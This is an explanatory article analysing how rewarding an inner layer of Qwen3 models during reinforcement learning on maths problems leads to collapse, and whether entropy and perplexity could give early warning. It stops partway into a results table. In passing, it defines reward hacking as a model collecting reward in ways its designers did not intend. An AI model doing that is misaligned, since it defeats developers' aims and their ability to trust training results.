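# Training a neural network's inner layers on the final reward: collapse, loss of fluency, and the warnings given by perplexity and entropy

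## What are inner layers, policies, entropy and perplexity?

A language model is a neural network that continues text using a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer beneath, modifies it and passes it on, and the last layer produces the output. Developers normally train the whole stack on that output. If the final answer to a maths problem is right, they adjust the network to make such answers more likely. They can also apply the same reward to what an inner layer (any layer before the last) would have output had the network stopped there. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*. A short period of inner-layer training followed by ordinary training improved their models' mathematical reasoning, but a longer period ruined it. Perplexity and entropy, two statistics that researchers often track during training, might serve as warnings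 of this damage. Both describe the probabilities a model assigns to words.

### From a hidden state to the next word

Language models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling program draws one and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where *blue*, *green* and *clear* are likely next words and *refrigerator* is unlikely.

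In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) explains how this applies to text, where the situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is the next token. A next-token distribution is therefore a policy. The last layer's distribution, which the model uses to generate text, is the full policy.

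Inside the network, each token position has its own vector, which was 512 numbers long in the original 2017 transformer and is longer in current models. The vector that a layer passes on is that layer's hidden state. Each layer adds to the vector it receives twice, first the output of an attention module, which brings in information from earlier positions, and then the output of a feed-forward network, which works on a single position. The vector is therefore a running sum of the layers' contributions, and Jurafsky and Martin follow common usage in calling it the residual stream.

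Write $H^0$ for the starting vector, and $A^i$ and $F^i$ for what the attention module and the feed-forward network of layer $i$ add. The hidden state after layer $l$ is

$$H^l = H^0 + \sum_{i=1}^{l}\left(A^i + F^i\right)$$

Carry the sum on to the last layer, $L$, and split it at $l$:

$$H^L = H^l + S^{l+1}, \qquad S^{l+1} = \sum_{i=l+1}^{L}\left(A^i + F^i\right)$$

The last hidden state is exactly an inner layer's state plus what the later layers add. Qwen3-4B, the open model from Alibaba on which Tan and colleagues ran many of their experiments, has 36 layers, so its final state is the state after layer 6 plus the contributions of layers 7 to 36. Each of those later layers computes its contribution from the state it receives. A change to layer 6 therefore affects the output both directly, through the sum, and indirectly, by changing what the later layers add.

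To get from the last hidden state to probabilities, the network multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each vocabulary item. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total:

$$P_j = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only four words, *blue*, *green*, *clear* and *refrigerator*, with scores of 1.39, 0.69, 0 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 4, 2, 1 and 1, which sum to about 8, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Current models also normalise the hidden state just before the unembedding, rescaling it to a standard size.

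### Reading an inner layer early

The same calculation can be applied to an inner layer. Its hidden state has the same length as the final one, so the unembedding matrix can turn it into scores, and softmax can turn those scores into a distribution over next tokens. This technique, called the logit lens, dates from 2020. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the lowest layers tended to produce nonsense, later layers tended to produce words of roughly the right kind, and a good guess tended to emerge some way before the last layer. The logit lens works as well as it does because layers add to a shared stream, so the network gains little by changing its coordinates from one layer to the next.

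*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on two open model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, nothing interpretable appeared before layer 21. The paper attributes this to drift, meaning that different layers may represent the same feature in different ways, while the unembedding matrix fits only the last layer's way. A later refinement, the Jacobian lens, corrects for drift by estimating how a change at a given layer affects the final layer on average. Anthropic published it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Even with the correction, readings from roughly the first third of the network were noisy and mostly uninterpretable. Those were other models, so the result does not transfer directly, but layer 6 of 36 is well inside the first third. It seems unsafe to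 assume that a distribution read from such a low layer is a rough draft of the model's answer.

The logit lens is a tool for looking. Tan and colleagues use nearly the same reading as something to train, and call it the internal layer policy:

$$\pi^l_{\text{Layer}} = \text{softmax}\left(H^l E_u^{\mathsf T}\right)$$

where $E_u$ is the unembedding matrix. Their version drops the normalisation step that the logit lens keeps, because including it made their entropy curves less stable. They also got better benchmark scores without it. The omission has a side effect: the length of the hidden state now feeds straight into how confident the distribution looks. Double the vector and all four scores in the example double too, which takes *blue* from 0.50 to 0.73 without any change in the order of the words.

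### Training on whether the answer is right

The reward in these experiments comes from a checking program. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the newest type of post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. The model produces several attempts at a problem, called rollouts. For a maths problem, the checker compares only the final answer with the known one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the intermediate steps are not marked. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the better attempts and lowers it for those in the worse ones.

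A bare 1 or 0 is a crude signal, since a correct answer to an easy question teaches less than a correct answer to a hard one. Training therefore compares each reward with a baseline. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a separate value function to estimate it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which takes the average reward over several answers to the same question instead. The advantage of answer $i$ is its distance from the group's average, in standard deviations:

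$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Tan and colleagues use groups of eight rollouts. If three are correct, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or about −0.77. If only one were correct, it would get +2.65, so rare successes have a larger effect on training. Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage, so training reinforces a muddled paragraph in a correct answer along with the rest.

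When all eight rollouts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and the formula gives zero divided by zero. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Clay and colleagues saw the effect of rare successes in a toy task where the model had to produce a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, learned it after about 40 steps without progress. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. At that rate, about 96 of every 100 groups of eight would contain no successes.

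GRPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can push the model. Let $r_{i,t}$ be the probability that the current model gives to token $t$ of answer $i$, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it produced the answer. Each token then contributes

$$f(r_{i,t},\hat A_i) = \begin{cases}\hat A_i\,\min(r_{i,t},\,1+\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat A_i > 0\\ \hat A_i\,\max(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat A_i \le 0\end{cases}$$

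to the quantity that training maximises. GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in the group, and then over questions. The cap at $1+\epsilon$ and the floor at $1-\epsilon$ are the clip, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2 in Tan and colleagues' experiments. Consider a token that had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it. If its answer was correct, raising the token's probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.12, and beyond that there is nothing more to gain. If its answer was wrong, the gain stops at 0.08. The clip acts only in the direction of the push, so a good token that other updates have knocked down to 0.05 still gets pulled back up.

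Each new batch comes from the updated model, so the clipping limits move with the model and don't keep it near its starting point. Ten batches at the limit would raise that token's probability from 0.10 to about 0.62.

### Entropy, perplexity and KL divergence on four words

Suppose the four-word model starts with the distribution above, and training shifts nearly all the probability to *blue*. For simplicity, suppose also that the model uses the same distribution at every position in a text.

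| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of *blue* | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Probability of *green* | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Probability of *clear* | 0.125 | 0.01 |
| Probability of *refrigerator* | 0.125 | 0.01 |
| Entropy, in nats | 1.21 | 0.17 |
| Perplexity of "blue green clear" | 4.0 | 21.8 |
| Perplexity of "blue blue blue" | 2.0 | 1.03 |

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_j P_j \ln P_j$$

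Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one word has all the probability and highest when all words are equally likely. The maximum is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, for four words and about 10.8 nats for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which word would be right or which word came next. Tan and colleagues get a single figure for each layer by averaging its entropy over the tokens the model generates.

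Perplexity does need a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of that text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln P(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right)$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, $w_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it and $N$ is the number of tokens. Before training, the model gives the words of "blue green clear" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. A model that guessed evenly among four words would get the same figure. After training, the perplexity of that text has gone up more than fivefold, while the perplexity of "blue blue blue" has dropped almost to 1, the lowest value possible. Entropy fell in the meantime. A perplexity figure is therefore hard to interpret unless it comes with the name of the model and a description of the text. The measure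 also applies to inner layers. With a decoder fitted to each layer, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found that perplexity falls from one layer to the next on the way to the output.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two distributions over the same words:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_j P_j \ln \frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order in which they are compared. With the trained distribution as $P$ and the starting one as $Q$, the divergence for the four words is 0.56 nats. Swapping them gives 1.10 nats. The second figure is larger because it weights each word by its old probability, so words that training has nearly eliminated contribute more.

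In reinforcement learning, developers usually use KL divergence to keep a model close to its starting version. They subtract a multiple of the divergence between the two from the reward. Clay and colleagues say this penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model collects reward in ways its designers did not intend, and a loss of fluency, where fluency means grammatical, coherent, non-repetitive text. Many recent training recipes for mathematics leave the penalty out. *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* both omit it to encourage exploration, and Tan and colleagues set its weight to zero. In these runs, the objective does not directly penalize a model for drifting away from ordinary prose if its final answer is correct.

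A proxy is the quantity that training optimises in place of the one people want. Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy up past the point where the wanted quantity starts to fall. A checker's verdict on the final answer is already a proxy for sound reasoning, and fitting an inner layer to that verdict takes training a step further from what people want, because users only read text from the last layer. Tan and colleagues call this fitting Internal Policy Alignment. "Alignment" here means fitting a layer to the training objective, whereas in writing about AI safety it usually means agreement with human values.

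## How is a final reward applied to an inner layer?

In Internal Policy Alignment (IPA), the full policy, not the inner layer, writes the answers. A checker marks them, and training then adjusts the probabilities that the inner layer gives to the tokens of those answers. IPA (named InterGRPO in the first version of the paper by Tan and colleagues) is GRPO with one term replaced.

### One step of IPA

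A training step on Qwen3-4B starts with 128 maths problems from a training set of 5,000. The full policy generates eight answers to each problem, 1,024 in all. The answers are checked and their advantages calculated exactly as in GRPO.

The training program then runs the answers back through the network. At every position it computes the probability that the chosen layer, say layer 6, gives to the token that the full policy actually wrote there. It needs this number twice, once from the weights that produced the answers and once from the current weights, and it divides the new by the old:

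$$\hat r_{i,t} = \frac{\pi^l_{\text{Layer}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi^l_{\text{Layer,old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of answer $i$, and $o_{i,<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The quantity to maximise is GRPO's, with this ratio in place of the full policy's:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{IPA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i,t}\frac{f(\hat r_{i,t},\hat A_i)}{G\,|o_i|}\right]$$

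where $f$ is the same clipped contribution as in GRPO and $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$. The expectation is over questions and over answers sampled from the full policy. Training makes 16 updates on each batch, using 32 problems at a time, before the full policy writes new answers. At the first update the old and current weights are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the clip does nothing. The clip starts to matter as the updates accumulate.

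As a result, layer 6 learns to predict the full policy's correct responses and to stop predicting its incorrect ones.

IPA teaches layer 6 little about the ordinary words that turn up in right and wrong answers alike. Suppose all eight answers are equally long and begin with the word "First". The correct answers raise layer 6's probability for that word, the wrong ones lower it, and these changes cancel because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Ordinary GRPO has the same property, but it trains the full policy, which can already write, whereas layer 6 probably can't.

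### The ratio does not correct for who wrote the text

When one policy writes the text and training changes another, the standard correction is an importance weight, which is the text's probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. For IPA, that would be layer 6's probability divided by the full policy's, but the actual ratio uses layer 6 in both the numerator and the denominator. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the ratio limits the size of the update and does not correct for which policy sampled the text.

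The correction would have been nearly useless here. If the full policy gave a token a probability of 0.5 and layer 6 gave it 0.00001, the importance weight would be 0.00002. In a correct answer, the push on a token scales with its weight, so this token would get almost no push. In a wrong answer it would get none, because the weight is already below the clip's lower limit of 0.8. When layer 6 supplies both probabilities, their ratio starts at 1 and the token gets a push of normal size, whether the answer is correct or wrong.

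The price is that IPA does not estimate how often layer 6 would solve a problem if it had to write the answer itself. The first update on a batch follows the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{\hat A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_t \ln \pi^l_{\text{Layer}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})\right]$$

where $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the full policy that wrote the batch. This is closer to imitation than to trial and error, with the full policy supplying both the examples to copy and the ones to avoid.

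The clip also means that a token's probability grows slowly if it starts low. Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), so a layer that spread its probability evenly would give each token about 0.0000066. If thirty batches each raised a token's probability by the full 20%, it would grow by a factor of about 237, to 0.0016. This estimate is rough, because the clip is not a hard ceiling (an update made for one token also moves others) and layer 6 may not start from an even spread. Still, it suggests that layer 6 could be far from able to write an answer by the end of a short IPA phase.

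### Two phases in one run

Bottom-up Policy Optimization, or BuPO, uses IPA for the first $s_{\text{inter}}$ steps of a run and ordinary GRPO for the rest:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{BuPO}} = \begin{cases}\mathcal{J}_{\text{IPA}} & \text{if } s_{\text{cur}} \le s_{\text{inter}}\\ \mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} & \text{if } s_{\text{cur}} > s_{\text{inter}}\end{cases}$$

where $s_{\text{cur}}$ is the current step. Sampling, checking and advantages work the same way in both phases. At the switch, the ratio stops using the inner layer's probabilities and starts using the last layer's. In the code that Tan and colleagues released, a user has two numbers to set beyond those for GRPO, namely the index of the inner layer and the number of inner steps. For their main experiments they chose these values:

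| Model | Layers | Inner layer | Inner steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 6 | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 6 | 20 |
| Llama-OctoThinker-3B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Llama-OctoThinker-8B | 32 | 31 | 20 |

The two OctoThinker models are versions of Meta's Llama with extra training on text meant to prepare them for reinforcement learning. The inner phase is short for every model. On Qwen3-4B it lasts 30 of the run's 300 steps and covers 3,840 problems, fewer than the training set contains.

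Tan and colleagues choose the layer by comparing the distribution read from a feed-forward network's output with the one read from its input. They pick the last layer where the output's distribution has higher entropy. This is layer 6 in both Qwen3 models, with 30 layers above it, and the second-to-last layer in the Llama models. "Bottom-up" describes the Qwen runs reasonably well, but in the Llama runs IPA trains every layer except the last, so the results for the two families are not really tests of the same intervention.

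### Which weights change

To see what IPA trains, follow the push on a single token down through the network. Let $u_j$ be the score of vocabulary item $j$, $P_j$ its probability, and $o$ the token that the full policy wrote. From the softmax formula,

$$\frac{\partial \ln P_o}{\partial u_j} = \mathbf{1}[j=o] - P_j$$

where $\mathbf{1}[j=o]$ is 1 for the written token and 0 for every other. In the four-word example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, a correct answer containing *blue* pushes the score of *blue* up by 0.5 units and the other three down by 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125.

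Each score is the product of the layer's hidden state $h$ and one row $e_j$ of the unembedding matrix, so the push splits in two:

$$\frac{\partial \ln P_o}{\partial e_j} = \left(\mathbf{1}[j=o] - P_j\right)h, \qquad \frac{\partial \ln P_o}{\partial h} = e_o - \sum_j P_j e_j$$

The left-hand formula changes the unembedding matrix, and it changes every row, since every vocabulary item has some probability. The right-hand one moves the hidden state towards the row of the written token and away from the average row. That push carries on down to whatever produced the hidden state. The state after layer 6 is the sum of the starting vector and the contributions of layers 1 to 6, so the push reaches the weights of those six layers and the input embedding, the matrix that supplies a starting vector for each token. No later layer appears in the sum. For the weights $\theta_k$ of layer $k$,

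$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{J}_{\text{IPA}}}{\partial \theta_k} = 0 \quad \text{whenever } k > l$$

From the dimensions in Qwen's published configuration file for Qwen3-8B, we can calculate that each layer has about 193 million weights, so six layers have about 1.16 billion. The input embedding and the unembedding matrix have about 620 million each. IPA on layer 6 thus trains roughly 2.4 billion of the model's 8.2 billion weights. Slightly more than half of the trained weights are in the two vocabulary matrices, including about a quarter in the unembedding matrix at the top of the network.

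### Do the higher layers stay as they were?

During the inner phase, IPA does not change the weights of the higher layers, because their gradient is zero. In a run on layer 6 of Qwen3-4B, layers 7 to 36 had the same weights at the end of the phase as at the start. Tan and colleagues conclude from the zero gradient that IPA strengthens the lower layers "without interfering with higher-level representations". But these representations are hidden states, which depend on a layer's input as well as its weights, so training the lower layers can still change them.

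Write $\delta H^l$ for a small change that IPA makes to the state after layer $l$. The final state is that state plus $S^{l+1}$, the sum of what the later layers add, so it changes by

$$\delta H^L \approx \delta H^l + \frac{\partial S^{l+1}}{\partial H^l}\,\delta H^l$$

The first term passes directly through the residual stream. The second is the change in the output of thirty fixed-weight layers when their input shifts. The final state would stay the same only if the two terms cancelled, and nothing in the objective rewards that.

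Changes to the unembedding matrix would affect the output even if every hidden state stayed the same, because the full policy computes its probabilities with the same matrix that IPA is adjusting to suit layer 6. With plain gradient descent, each row changes by some multiple of layer 6's hidden states, so the effect on the final scores depends on how far those states point in the same direction as the last layer's. If the two were at right angles, the final scores would not change. That seems unlikely, because the last state contains layer 6's state as one of its parts, and Tan and colleagues found that the two became more similar as inner training went on. (They used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the change to each weight separately, so the argument holds only approximately for their runs.) A developer could avoid this effect on the final scores by freezing the matrix during the inner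 phase or giving layer 6 its own copy, though the higher layers would still receive altered inputs.

Some models are tied, meaning they also use the unembedding matrix as their input embedding. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists Qwen3-4B as tied and Qwen3-8B as untied, and Qwen's configuration file for Qwen3-8B also lists it as untied. OctoThinker-3B is based on Llama 3.2 3B, and PyTorch's function for building that model, *llama3_2_3b*, ties the two matrices by default. So at least two of the four models in the BuPO experiments appear to be tied, and at least one is not.

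In a tied model, an update that lowers the probability layer 6 assigns to *refrigerator* also changes the vector that enters the network whenever *refrigerator* appears in a prompt. IPA changes the input embedding of an untied model too, but there the gradient reaches only the rows for tokens in the batch, whereas in a tied model it reaches all 151,669 rows. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B differ in this respect as well as in size, which complicates comparisons between them.

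So the claim of no interference holds for little besides the higher layers' weights. But interference isn't necessarily harmful. When BuPO works, it is presumably because changes to the lower layers alter what happens in the higher ones, and the GRPO phase then trains all the layers together, which lets the higher ones adapt.

### Leaving out the normalisation

Qwen3 models normalise the last hidden state before the unembedding, using a method called RMSNorm. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g$:

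$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the list, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant (one millionth in Qwen3-8B) that prevents division by zero. The internal layer policy skips this step. Strictly speaking, then, it is not what the model would output if it stopped at layer 6, and the same formula applied to the last layer would not give the full policy either.

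Since the length of the hidden state now affects the distribution, training can also raise a token's probability just by lengthening the vector, provided the token's score is already above the probability-weighted average. The vector's length also affects later layers. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the models use pre-normalisation, in which each attention module and feed-forward network normalises its input. If IPA doubled the vectors after layer 6 without changing their directions, the attention module of layer 7 would add the same contribution as before to a vector twice as long, so its contribution would make up a smaller share of the sum.

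Tan and colleagues justify leaving out the normalisation with an ablation, a test that changes one component and keeps the rest. They trained Qwen3-4B using BuPO with and without normalisation, then scored both versions on AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with 32 attempts at each problem. The model got 36.88% right without normalisation and 32.29% with it, compared with 32.19% when trained with ordinary GRPO. On this benchmark, restoring the normalisation removes nearly all of BuPO's advantage over GRPO.

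With only thirty problems, a gap of 44 answers could come from two problems that one model nearly always solves and the other almost never does. Still, the gain is hard to credit to rewarding an early layer alone, since the normalised version rewards the same layer for the same answers. The formula in the appendix of the paper's first version includes the normalisation, so anyone who used it to replicate the method would have built the version that did no better than GRPO on AIME24.

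### The proxy is the inner layer's distribution

IPA uses the same reward as ordinary GRPO, an exact check of the final answer. During the inner phase, however, the updates optimise the probabilities that an inner layer gives to the full policy's correct and incorrect answers, on the assumption that improving the inner layer's distribution will also improve the full policy. That distribution is therefore the proxy, whereas in much work on over-optimisation the proxy is the reward itself, typically a score from a second model that predicts human ratings. The objective has no term that tests the assumption, but the rollouts still come from the full policy, so the share of correct answers in each new batch measures its accuracy on the training problems.

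## What happens when one inner layer is trained alone?

Tan and colleagues first tested IPA with no GRPO phase after it. They ran it on three layers of Qwen3-4B, one layer per run, and compared it with ordinary GRPO. In the first version of their paper, they report that the inner-layer runs collapsed after about 50 steps, meaning that the full policy sharply lost its ability to produce correct or coherent text. This happened even though IPA did not change the weights of any layer above the chosen one.

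### The runs and the three layers

The training problems came from DeepMath, a collection of hard maths problems whose answers a program can check. Qwen3-4B can write a long chain of reasoning before answering, but the prompt in these runs supplied an empty chain, so the model went straight to a worked solution and put its final answer in a box. Answers could be up to 7,168 tokens long. The sampling temperature was 1.0, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. The objective had no term for entropy, so any change in entropy was a side effect of the training.

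Seeing the same problems again is unlikely to have caused the collapse. A run could last up to 300 steps, and at 128 problems a step, the 5,000 problems run out after 39 steps. A collapse at step 50 therefore comes early in the second pass, after about 800 weight updates. A 300-step GRPO run goes through the same problems more than seven times and still improves the model.

Tan and colleagues chose the layers to train with the same entropy comparison they used to pick layer 6 for BuPO. In Qwen3-4B, entropy rises across the feed-forward networks of layers 1 to 6, stays about level across those of layers 7 to 26 and falls across those of layers 27 to 36. They call these regions exploration, integration and convergence. They trained layer 6 (the end of exploration), layer 26 (the end of integration) and layer 35 (the last inner layer). The target also determines how many layers keep their old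 weights under IPA, which is one for layer 35, ten for layer 26 and thirty for layer 6.

### What happened to the full policy

Tan and colleagues tracked the reward, the entropy of the full policy and the length of the answers. The reward measures the accuracy of the full policy, not of the inner layer, so it can fall while the inner layer improves on the objective IPA trains it on.

With IPA at layer 35, the model began to repeat itself and its answers became far too long, even though IPA there trains nearly everything that GRPO trains. An answer that repeats itself up to the 7,168-token limit will usually be cut off before it reaches the boxed result, so the checker would mark it wrong. The entropy of the full policy still stayed close to normal, fluctuating a little before it settled near that of the GRPO run.

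The objective may make such repetition slow to unlearn. It divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length, so a token in a wrong answer of 7,168 tokens gets one seventh of the push it would get in a wrong answer of 1,024 tokens. Ordinary GRPO also divides by length, so this can't be the whole explanation. Unlike GRPO, IPA applies the push to layer 35's distribution, while layer 36, whose weights IPA cannot change, still adds its contribution before the program samples a token. Teaching layer 35 to stop predicting a repeated phrase therefore doesn't guarantee that the full policy stops writing it.

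With layer 26 as the target, the entropy of the full policy rose and became unstable. Tan and colleagues generally treat higher entropy as exploration, some of which is useful in reinforcement learning because a model can't be rewarded for an answer it never tries. But in a run that later collapses, rising entropy may only mean that the model has become less sure of ordinary words. Sampling at temperature 1.0 then produces more unlikely tokens, and each one becomes part of the context for the tokens that follow.

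The layer 6 run was the steadiest of the three. The entropy of the full policy grew smoothly, and the answers came closer in length to those of the GRPO run. But it was no safer over a longer run. When Tan and colleagues trained layer 6 for 50 steps and then switched to GRPO, the model finished below its untrained starting point. Someone watching only entropy and answer length would probably have picked layer 6 as the healthiest run.

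The revised version of the paper describes the experiment more mildly. In the section on these runs, Tan and colleagues no longer give a step number or use the word "collapse". They describe repetition, unstable entropy and a deterioration that comes "with prolonged optimization". They conclude that "limited internal alignment steps are preferable", which is the same advice as before, but they do not say in that section that the damage appeared within the first sixth of a 300-step run.

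*OISD* (Liu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) cites the collapse as a sign that this kind of training should last only a limited number of steps. In its own method, GRPO trains the last layer throughout while an inner layer learns to match it. The paper reports the earlier finding of collapse without replicating it. Its BuPO scores for Qwen3-4B are identical to the originals to the second decimal place, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them. The evidence for collapse under IPA alone seems to come from one group and one model, apparently with a single run per layer. The basic result is probably sound, given how badly the longer inner phases turned out in the same group's BuPO runs, but "about 50 steps" may well depend on the model, the learning rate and the number of updates per batch.

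### What changed inside the layer 6 run

In the layer 6 run, Tan and colleagues found that the hidden state after layer 6 became more similar to those of the higher layers, including the last, as training went on. They call this feature refinement, and take it to mean that an early layer had acquired reasoning features that normally appear only in later layers.

There is a duller explanation that could account for at least part of the similarity. The last hidden state is the layer 6 state plus everything the later layers add, $H^{36} = H^6 + S^7$. Suppose the similarity measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is the usual choice, and suppose for simplicity that $H^6$ and $S^7$ are at right angles. Then

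$$\cos\left(H^6, H^{36}\right) = \frac{\lVert H^6\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert H^6\rVert^2 + \lVert S^7\rVert^2}}$$

If $S^7$ is four times as long as $H^6$, the similarity is 0.24. If $H^6$ then doubles in length while $S^7$ stays the same, the similarity rises to 0.45, even though $H^6$ points in the same direction as before and layer 6 has learned no new features. IPA can work by lengthening the hidden state, so this may be what happened. Measuring the vectors' lengths would help to settle the question, as would testing whether a simple classifier can extract more about the solution from layer 6 after training than before.

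The distribution read from layer 6 also became narrower. Tan and colleagues plot the entropy change, which is the entropy after layer 6 minus the entropy after layer 5, and describe the trend as progressive convergence. IPA on layer 6 also trains layer 5, so a fall in this difference means that layer 6 narrowed relative to layer 5. The length of the vector could again be a factor, because doubling it in the four-word example lowers the entropy from 1.21 to 0.82 nats.

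Training layer 6 with IPA lowered that layer's entropy but raised the entropy of the full policy. This is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that a sharper early layer gives later layers better input. The later layers had learned to use the output of the original layer 6, and IPA did not train them to use the new output during this run.

Tan and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between layer 6's policy and the policies of later layers. They report that layer 6 stayed well aligned with the later layers early in the run, but that the match deteriorated as training continued. The hidden states grew more alike while the distributions drifted apart, which is possible because cosine similarity ignores length, whereas a distribution computed without normalisation depends on it. If two hidden states point in the same direction but one is twice as long as the other, their cosine similarity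 is 1, the highest possible value. If the shorter one gives the four words their original probabilities, the KL divergence of the longer one's distribution from the shorter one's is 0.12 nats. Differences in direction that barely affect the cosine can also matter if they fall along the rows of the unembedding matrix that separate one likely token from another.

So the similarity curve could keep improving after the layers' predictions had begun to diverge. Of the two measures, KL divergence is more relevant to writing text because it compares token probabilities. But it still only compares layer 6 with other layers, so low divergence doesn't prove that the text is good. If the later layers' policies were also getting worse, layer 6 could match them closely and the text would still be bad.

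Finally, the perplexity of the full policy rose. Tan and colleagues say this happened as the match between layer 6 and the later layers worsened. In the revised version, their caption and discussion identify the model but not the text on which they measured perplexity, and the meaning of the rise depends on that text.

If perplexity was measured on answers the model had just written, it would add almost nothing to the entropy curve, which was already rising for the full policy in this run. At temperature 1.0, the program samples tokens from the same probabilities used to compute the entropy, so the perplexity of a model's own fresh answers is roughly the exponential of its average entropy. For example, if the average entropy rose from 0.3 to 0.6 nats, perplexity would rise from about 1.35 to about 1.82. If perplexity was measured on a fixed set of good solutions, a rise would mean that the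 model had become worse at predicting text that people want, which would be much more direct evidence of damage.

### Did perplexity rise before the reward fell?

Perplexity would work as an early warning only if it started rising before the reward started falling. Tan and colleagues do not claim that it did. They put the collapse at about 50 steps but don't say at which step perplexity began to rise, and "after 50 steps" doesn't establish when accuracy first began to slip. They describe the rise in perplexity as coinciding with the deterioration in KL divergence, not with a change in the reward.

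Tan and colleagues also plot reward and perplexity in separate graphs and do not compare their timing, so the published account does not establish that perplexity changes before reward. Their code page provides scripts for training and for plotting entropy, but they mention no training logs that would let others compare reward and perplexity step by step. Someone could rerun the experiment with those scripts and record both at every step.

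The first version of the paper comes closest to explaining which happens first, the rise in perplexity or the fall in accuracy. In it, Tan and colleagues attribute the collapse to a mismatch between the policy that writes the answers and the policy being trained, and say that this mismatch raises perplexity. If they are right, perplexity should probably rise no later than accuracy falls. But this is a prediction from a proposed cause, and in their revised discussion of the same curves they say only that the two changes coincide. Even if perplexity does rise first, the gap might be too short for it to be a useful warning.

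The reward also shows a collapse fairly quickly, which makes it hard for another signal to improve on it. Each step produces 1,024 new answers from the full policy. If about half are correct, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 1.6 percentage points when all the answers are independent, and 4.4 points at the extreme where the eight answers to each problem are either all right or all wrong. A sudden drop of 20 points would therefore be visible within a single step. A slow decline would be harder to see because each batch contains different problems, which vary in difficulty. Perplexity on a fixed text avoids that source of noise, so it might be better at detecting a slow decline.

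The BuPO runs give a rough idea of how early a warning would have to come. A model that switched to GRPO after 30 steps on layer 6 finished better than one trained with GRPO throughout, but a model that switched after 50 steps never recovered, even with GRPO for the rest of the run. Much of the lasting harm must therefore have occurred by step 50, around when the first version places the collapse. An alarm well before step 30 might have stopped training that was still useful. The warning would therefore have to come within a window of perhaps twenty steps, and a developer who waited for the reward to collapse outright would have been too late.

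## How much inner-layer training helps, and how much ruins the model?

Lengthening the inner phase from 50 steps to 70 left Qwen3-4B barely able to solve problems at all, even after GRPO. Tan and colleagues measured accuracy on four benchmarks: AMC23 (40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions), MATH500 (500 problems from a larger collection called MATH), AIME24, and its 2025 counterpart AIME25, which also has 30 problems. The model tried each AIME problem 32 times and each of the others 16 times. These are its percentages of correct answers:

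| Training of Qwen3-4B | AMC23 | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | Average |
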